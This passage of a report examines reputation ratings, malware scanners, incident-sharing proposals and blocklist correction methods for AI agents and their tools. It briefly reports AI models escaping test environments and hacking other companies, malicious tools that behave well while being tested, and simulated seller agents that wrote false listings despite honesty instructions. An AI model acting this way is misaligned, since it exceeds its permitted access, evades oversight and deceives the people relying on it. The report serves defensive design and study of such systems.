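Their payment data raise further doubts about the test. On Base, 770 ratings cite some proof of payment, and the test flagged the reviewers behind 713 of them, or 92.6%. It flagged the reviewers behind the same percentage of ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that a claim of payment is worthless because nobody verifies it. But 669 of the 770 ratings cite a code that matches an actual payment, and the test must have flagged the reviewers behind at least 612 of these, since it did not flag those behind only 57 of the 770.

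The reviewers may have copied codes from other people's payments, or paid agents that they controlled themselves. The test may also flag genuine customers about as often as fake ones. Checking whether each reviewer had made the payment it cited would help to decide between these explanations. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the test flags reviewers known to be independent. So although the 59% to 91% of reviewers that they flagged have a common source of money, an unknown share of them may be honest.

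Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers had raised an agent's score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all of them were promoting agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard should group reviewers by funder or verified identity by default, and should limit each group's influence. If a group consisted of an exchange's customers, thousands of unrelated people might have to share one reviewer's influence.

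### Filters built on top of the registry

ERC-8004 warns that summaries that don't filter by reviewer are open to Sybil attacks, and it never offered the raw average as a trust score. It describes its contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expects other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The deployed summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings it should count.

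This reasonably answers the example with 1,552 ratings, because a simple filter defeats that attack. QuickNode's explorer counts only values between 0 and 100 with approved tags, and gives less weight to wallets with a short history. But Xiong and colleagues reply that the network of services that would rate the reviewers doesn't exist yet. Any filter also has to work with the same ratings, nearly all of which lack evidence. If a service removed every reviewer flagged by the funding test, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have no score.

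Filters can also introduce mistakes. QuickNode lists accidentally rating the wrong agent as one reason to withdraw a rating. The withdrawn rating no longer affects the agent's average, but frequent withdrawals lower a separate reliability score for the agent. An agent's reliability score can therefore fall because others corrected their mistakes about it. A slanderer might also file and withdraw ratings deliberately to lower that score.

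Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes a standard risk score from 0 to 100, based on five kinds of verification. Another draft Ethereum standard includes a denial signal, separate from its trust levels, that would work more like a blocklist. But *AgentValve* points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money an agent may risk by relying on it.

For now, bad ratings on one blockchain seem to have little effect on the others. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.05. Some projects want to combine an agent's ratings across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues warn that this would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the rest unless each one first improved its own ratings.

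### Scanners in skill marketplaces

Skill marketplaces publish verdicts from automated scanners, and these verdicts often conflict. *After the Party*, a 2026 study of ClawHub, found that its three scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings that all three had covered (23,702 of 61,990). In Koc and colleagues' data, for any two of the scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

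How a subscriber interprets a scanner's labels can matter more than which scanner it uses. According to *After the Party* (2026), ClawHub's language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". An agent using these ratings would block 22,863 skills if it refused everything flagged, but only one if it refused just the malicious skills.

Flag rates also differ between studies. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of ClawHub's skills, whereas in *After the Party* it flagged less than 8%. The two studies collected their data at different times and may have interpreted VirusTotal's labels differently. ClawHub may also have removed some of the flagged skills in the meantime.

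*After the Party* compared the scanners' results with a reference set of 276 cases to estimate how many flags were correct. About 51% of VirusTotal's flags were correct, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 63%. Other researchers first classified skills as malicious or harmless, then tested scanners on them.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% |
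| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local checks | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, code checks only | 0% | 0.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% |

Cisco's scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and almost none in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026). The tests used different skills and settings, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a skill as flagged if the default scanner raised even one alert. An operator therefore can't assume a scanner's published error rate will hold for its own marketplace.

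A scanner with rates like those in the table's first row would be unworkable on a real marketplace, where most skills are harmless. It would catch 91% of malicious skills but also flag 55% of harmless ones. ClawHub rated 206 of Koc and colleagues' 67,453 skills "malicious". If those ratings were correct, the scanner would find 188 of the 206 but also flag about 37,000 harmless skills. The 60 harmless skills in the test may have been harder to judge than most, in which case it would flag fewer harmless skills than that.

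None of these studies measured whether marketplaces copy one another's verdicts, but marketplaces do openly import verdicts from outside companies. ClawHub shows VirusTotal's verdicts, and another marketplace, Skills.sh, shows those of Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket. Koc and colleagues reported that VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious. The model that wrote the final verdicts may have relied on VirusTotal's, or both may have independently detected the same malware. Dated verdicts like those Zhu and colleagues collected might help distinguish between these explanations, but Koc and colleagues' data cover only the latest version of each skill.

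### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies are also planning to exchange reports about agents that cause security incidents. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face.

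Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to disclose cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. Members would also report some near misses and keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days.

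SAFE members would often be reporting failures of their own systems, so withheld reports are probably a bigger risk than false accusations. SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection when they disclose something damaging. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that near misses would be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes them otherwise. They are also the easiest to leave out, since no victim is likely to complain.

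SAFE would most resemble a shared blocklist if it published detection rules and machine-readable policies, as the draft allows. Subscribers' software could then apply the rules automatically. Good rules might be hard to write because, as Krell notes, agents' failures often vary from one run to the next and leave no signature to match. A broad rule against probing could also block legitimate security tests.

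Confidential reporting may encourage companies to report incidents, but it makes the resulting rules harder to check. Suppose a model's developer, a cloud provider and the victim all report the same break-in. SAFE's analysts could see that the three reports describe one incident, but a subscriber that received only the finished rule could not.

The draft proposes independent governance so that no single company controls the findings, and would let government agencies take part only as observers. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* objects that a system created mainly by organisations close to the leading AI markets will reflect those organisations' concerns. It calls for wider participation before the pilot phase, because the categories and working relationships will be set by the time the pilot ends.

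In its announcement, the Linux Foundation promises affected organisations prompt notice, but it doesn't describe how a developer could dispute a finding, who would withdraw a faulty rule, or how subscribers would learn of the withdrawal. The 90-day update covers the member's repairs, not errors in SAFE's conclusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the SAFE draft. In September 2026, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the alliance could add an appeal procedure before the exchange begins.

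## Tests of ways to limit the damage

An appeal procedure would let SAFE correct a faulty rule after publishing it. Other remedies apply earlier, when someone files a report, an operator merges lists, or a subscriber decides how to treat a listed tool. Each can let some real threats through, and much of the evidence for these earlier remedies comes from email rather than agents.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where the evidence comes from | How it can let threats through |
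|---|---|---|---|
| Counting origins | The decision to list or block | Arithmetic, and partial tests with teams of agents | A single true warning counts for less |
| Confidence, expiry and revocation fields | What an entry asserts and how long it lasts | Standards and software documentation | An entry expires while the threat is still active |
| Merging lists selectively | Which imported entries a subscriber keeps | Email and network traffic from 2016 | Attackers that resemble trusted contacts get an exemption |
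| Graded response and retesting | What a subscriber does about an entry | A simulation with scripted agents, and experience with email | A restricted or retested tool can still do harm |
| Appeals and corrections | Removal of the entry | Operators' experience and incident reports | Real offenders get themselves delisted |
| Penalties based on complaints | The incentive to be honest | A simulated market with AI agents | Small lies go unpunished |

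### Counting origins instead of warnings

An agent finds twelve warnings about a tool in a marketplace where 1% of the tools are malicious. Each warning either copies another one or comes from a detector that catches 80% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. As in the earlier example with five detectors, one warning from a detector raises the chance that the tool is malicious to 29%. If the other eleven warnings are copies, the chance stays at 29%. If one of the eleven comes from a second detector that examined the tool independently and the rest are copies, the chance rises to 94%.

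Requiring two origins means missing more threats. If only two detectors check the marketplace's 10,000 tools, both will flag 64 of the 100 malicious tools and about four harmless ones. A subscriber that acted on one detector's flags would block 80 malicious tools and 198 harmless ones. Fewer threats are missed as more detectors take part. With five detectors, at least two would flag 99 of the malicious tools. But the first victim's warning has no effect until someone else confirms it.

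The 94% figure also depends on the detectors making independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between the errors of models from different families, although on a different task. With that correlation, two detectors would both flag 68 malicious tools and 54 harmless ones, so a tool flagged by both would have only a 56% chance of being malicious.

To count origins, a subscriber needs each report to include:

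- an identifier for the original observation, which every copy keeps
- who made the observation and, if it was an agent, its owner and language model
- what the observer saw, when, and in which version of the tool
- links to any other reports that the reporter relied on.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar method called taint tracing, in which each piece of data carries a tag showing its origin through every later step. The report was funded by the Australian government and draws on published research and consultation with industry. It suggests controls but makes no policy recommendations. Its descriptions of how the controls would stop an attack are illustrations rather than test results.

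Two experiments with agents come closer to testing the effect of counting origins, but neither shows how much it would help by itself. Xie and colleagues' software combined tracking origins with checks against known facts, and MiniRep combined its limit on copies of one model with other features.

Honest copying is easier to detect than forgery, because an attacker can leave out the links, have a language model reword one accusation twelve times, and file each version from a different account. Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified owner, so that a reputation service can disregard endorsements that all come from one party. They report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of roughly 88 each. Owning many agents isn't deceptive in itself, but a service that counted each agent as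 an independent source would greatly overestimate its evidence.

Verifying who owns each source would not help against staged evidence. When Li, Lu and colleagues got their harmless mail servers onto 14 blocklists, most of the providers had observed the mail themselves, so a subscriber would have counted several origins even though one party had caused all the observations.

### Confidence, expiry and revocation in STIX

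STIX is a standard format for threat feeds that already has room for much of this information. The specification from OASIS (2025), the standards body that maintains STIX, defines these fields:

- The creator field identifies who made the entry. Creators can leave it out to stay anonymous, in which case nobody can tell whether two entries share an origin.
- The confidence field holds a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is. If it is missing, the confidence is unspecified.
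- The revoked field marks an entry that its creator no longer considers valid. Only the creator can set it, and it can't be undone.
- A "derived-from" link connects an entry to an earlier one on which it is based.

STIX also lets creators give an indicator (a description of what to look for) an end date, but doesn't require one.

These rules determine which copies a correction can reach. Suppose feed A publishes a warning about a harmless tool. Feed B republishes it unchanged, so it must keep the original identifier. Feed C adds a comment, so its version becomes a new entry with a new identifier. When A revokes the warning, B's subscribers can match the revocation to their copy, but C's version stays valid until C revokes it. STIX recommends, but does not require, that C publish a link to A's entry.

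The specification also lets each program decide what to do with a revoked entry. In one of its examples, a subscriber deletes the entry but keeps a record that its creator revoked it, and ignores any older version that arrives later. This would stop two operators from endlessly reimporting each other's deleted entries, provided that neither had changed the identifier.

Confidence values are easy to misuse. Twelve copies of a warning with a confidence of 90 provide no more evidence than one copy, and someone who deliberately files a false warning can set its confidence to 100.

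OASIS tests whether STIX products work together, and those tests include sharing confidence values. EclecticIQ's threat-intelligence platform has handled imported confidence values since version 2.9.0, according to its documentation, *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*. Software can therefore pass these values on, but this doesn't show that subscribers treat doubtful entries more cautiously. Most of the network operators that Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed did not weigh blocklist entries against other evidence, so they may have had little use for a confidence value.

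MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, keeps warning lists of entities that often cause false alarms, such as popular websites and public DNS servers. Checking against such lists could have caught many of the popular sites that Li, Dunn and colleagues found in threat feeds. But criminals also use popular services to host malware, so a subscriber will miss fewer threats if somebody reviews each match than if a match automatically exempts the entry. The same is true of popular agent tools, since an attacker who took over an exempt tool could reach many agents before anyone blocked it.

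### Merging lists while protecting known contacts

A subscriber that merges several lists also merges their mistakes. In *BLAG* (2020), Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu describe a system that combines lists while estimating which entries would block legitimate senders. They collected 157 public blocklists over 11 months in 2016 and compared them with legitimate traffic to three networks. For each network, a few lists caused nearly all the false positives, but no list caused them for all three, so removing one list would not have solved the problem for every network.

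BLAG instead makes a separate list for each subscriber:

1. It scores each address on each blocklist. The score is 1 while the address is listed and falls towards 0 after its removal.
2. It adds an artificial list of addresses that the subscriber knows to be legitimate, each with a score of 1.
3. It estimates how every other address would score on the artificial list. For this it uses a recommendation system like those that suggest films, which looks for hidden features that explain the known scores.
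4. It drops the known legitimate addresses and any others with a high estimated score, then merges the rest.
5. It extends some entries to the surrounding block of 256 addresses, unless the block contains a known or predicted legitimate address.

In an example from the paper, a known legitimate address scores 0, 0.7 and 0.4 on three blocklists, and a second address scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Because the two addresses score similarly on the last two lists, BLAG estimates a score of 0.84 for the second address on the artificial list. With a threshold of 0.8, BLAG would leave the second address off the merged blocklist.

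To test BLAG on email, the researchers collected the addresses of legitimate senders from 37 volunteers' Gmail accounts and the addresses of spammers from public inboxes. They trained BLAG on the known legitimate senders from the first week of June 2016, adjusted its settings using the second week, and tested it on the last 16 days.

| Method | Spam sources listed | Legitimate senders wrongly listed |
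|---|---|---|
| Merge everything ever listed | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without step 5 | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Merge everything and extend entries to blocks without known legitimate senders | 70.4% | 16.2% |
| BLAG with step 5 | 69.7% | 5% |

Without step 5, BLAG removed most of the false positives and missed almost no additional spam sources. Some of this improvement may come from exempting known senders, which plain merging didn't do. The predictions helped more clearly when BLAG extended entries to whole blocks. In the email test and two tests on network attacks, exempting only the blocks with known legitimate addresses left 4% to 13% of legitimate sources on the list. Adding the predictions reduced this to 0.5% to 5%.

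Blocking 5% of legitimate senders would still be far too much for everyday email, but Ramanathan and colleagues designed BLAG for emergencies, when a network may have to block traffic crudely to stay online. BLAG also can't find attackers in a block of 256 addresses if none of its sources has ever listed an address there. In an attack on one of the internet's main DNS servers, it identified only 6.4% of the attacking addresses.

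A company could adapt BLAG to agents by treating the tools its agents already use as the known legitimate examples. The first test should probably check whether this works better than a simple allowlist of those tools. The trusted examples might include a tool that secretly copies passwords, and the system would then exempt similar tools from blocking.

### Graded responses and retesting

A subscriber doesn't have to refuse everything on a list. Suppose that using a malicious tool would cost an agent's owner L times as much as refusing a harmless one. If p is the chance that the tool is malicious, refusing is the better choice when pL is greater than 1 − p, or

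p > 1 / (1 + L)

An agent with access to customer records might set L at 100 and refuse any tool with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious. An agent that converts units in public data might set L at 2, which raises the threshold to 33%. A tool flagged by one detector has a 29% chance of being malicious, so the first agent should refuse it and the second could use it.

Agents also have options between refusing a tool and using it freely. They can ask their owner, give the tool only invented data, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach passwords or other systems. Mail servers can similarly treat a listing as one factor in a spam score, and Lewis and Sergeant want list operators to say when a list is meant for that use.

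In Cairn's simulation with scripted agents, choosing partners in proportion to their scores avoided the evidence trap that a strict cut-off caused, but agents kept giving some tasks to partners that always answered wrongly.

Retesting can provide new evidence without exposing ordinary users to blocked tools. Suppose a subscriber in the marketplace example has blocked 278 tools because one detector flagged them. An equally accurate, independent detector then retests them all, and the subscriber unblocks every tool that passes.

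| Condition for unblocking a tool | Harmless tools unblocked, of 198 | Malicious tools unblocked, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One clean retest | 194 | 16 |
| Two clean retests by different detectors | 190 | 3 |

Two retests therefore correct nearly all the false positives and release few malicious tools. But this calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. A malicious tool that recognises when it is being tested, and behaves well during the test, could pass any number of retests.

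Lewis and Sergeant set limits on retesting mail servers that blocklist operators have listed as insecure. An operator should have a specific reason for a test, such as an existing listing, and should run automated tests no more than once every 24 hours. The tests must not harm the server, and they should stop within a reasonable time after the owner fixes the problem. Similar limits would suit tests of agent tools, because each call can cost the tool's developer money.

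In the BLAG study, on average, 29.3% of the listed addresses left a blocklist and later returned to it. About 91% of the returns happened within 30 days, so a month of closer checks after delisting would cover most of them. A relisting doesn't prove renewed abuse, though, since a faulty detector may have repeated its mistake.

### Appeals, corrections and closing a list

Much of Lewis and Sergeant's advice on correcting errors concerns what a blocklist operator should do before they occur. The operator should record why each entry exists and, preferably, publish that record without details that would help spammers, such as the location of a spam trap. Its criteria for removing an entry should correspond to its reasons for adding it. It must not use its own list to block removal requests, because that would stop the people who need to appeal from doing so. If removals aren't automatic, more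 than one administrator should be able to make them.

Fast removal also helps real offenders. A list that removes anyone on request relies on detecting offenders again, and Lewis and Sergeant suggest limiting the number of requests and making people wait longer after repeated ones. Detecting them again works for an active spammer, but it would work less well for an agent tool that steals a password once in a thousand uses, because a detector could take a long time to catch it.

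An operator that wants to close a list should announce the closure at least a month in advance and must not list the entire internet. Lewis and Sergeant suggest directing queries to addresses where no server exists. Each lookup then fails slowly, which may prompt administrators to investigate, but no mail server receives a false listing. The operator should also keep the list's domain name indefinitely so that a new owner can't start answering the queries. These recommendations come from a consensus among people with experience of spam lists, not from controlled tests.

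Developers of agent tools would first need to know that an operator had listed them. A registry could send a notice with the evidence to the developer's registered contact. The evidence could help an honest developer find a fault or dispute the entry, but it could also help an attacker avoid detection next time. The registry might reveal the harmful behaviour but not the test that uncovered it, much as a spam list can publish its reasons for listing a sender without revealing its spam-trap addresses.

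A successful appeal to one operator doesn't correct the copies that other services hold. Eighteen antivirus vendors were still flagging Panda's harmless file after Kaspersky Lab had withdrawn its detection. Even if every service copies withdrawals, a correction can take six days to pass through a chain of three services that each copy from the one before every 48 hours. Operators could speed this up by sending withdrawals directly to everyone who received the original entry, but they would have to know who those recipients were.

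Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty with digital credentials that prove an agent's identity. If no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, no one can reliably tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems issue credentials that expire quickly, like short-lived website certificates, but Reid and colleagues consider this a poor fit for long-running agents.

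A channel that distributes corrections quickly also needs protection. An attacker who took over an operator's account could use it to withdraw true warnings from every subscriber at once. The STIX rule that only the creator can revoke an entry prevents outsiders from doing this openly. It also means nobody can revoke a mistaken entry whose creator has disappeared, so subscribers need their own way to override such entries.

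### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the truth

Paying reporters whose verdicts match those of others could encourage honest reports, but it would also reward copying, as comparative antivirus tests did. EscRepVote instead penalises reporters for false accusations. It needs a model to check what the accused agent did, which isn't always possible.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a related problem in a simulated market where agents built on four language models wrote product listings for competing brands. In a preliminary test, between 63% and 80% of the features the agents added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only buyers' complaints, some of which were mistaken.

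Penalizing sellers in proportion to complaints hurts honest ones. Suppose a seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, recovers by ρ(1 − r) each round, and falls by c times the complaint rate. If a share q of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller's reputation settles where the two effects balance, at 1 − cq/ρ. Raising c to deter liars therefore also lowers every honest seller's reputation.

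Yang and colleagues' mechanism, CARP, forgives complaints up to a set level. The penalty is

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate and τ is the level that the platform forgives, about 7.5% in the experiments. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie leads to fewer complaints.

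Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under a standard score that averages a seller's whole history. When Yang and colleagues removed the forgiven margin from CARP, honest sellers kept 89%.

The margin also protects sellers that deliberately mislead only a small share of their buyers. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a seller that misleads a tenth of its buyers has a complaint rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%, or 7.5%. That rate is low enough for the seller to continue indefinitely without a penalty.

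CARP protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, because the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. The agents lied much less when each fall in reputation led software to add a note prompting them to reconsider what might have caused it. A version that kept the lesson in memory cut the share of false features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A real platform may not be able to add such a note, since an agent's owner usually controls its instructions.

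Yang and colleagues did not test deliberately false complaints, which are the bigger danger for a shared blocklist. At a rate of 5%, an honest seller with 1,000 sales would get about 50 mistaken complaints, so roughly 25 deliberately false ones would use up the margin. After that, each complaint would penalize a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero, because λ is about 3.6. The feature meant to deter trusted liars would therefore also make false complaints more effective against trusted sellers.

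Reid and colleagues say reputation systems for agents should encourage negative reports, because language models that pass on gossip about one another tend to give too much weight to praise. They also call for systems that outsiders can audit and that resist Sybil identities, and they found no deployed system that met their requirements. More negative reports would reveal more real threats, but rewarding every complaint would also reward slander. A service could reward only reports of failures that a second party can reproduce. That would exclude many false accusations, but also true reports of tools that rarely misbehave.
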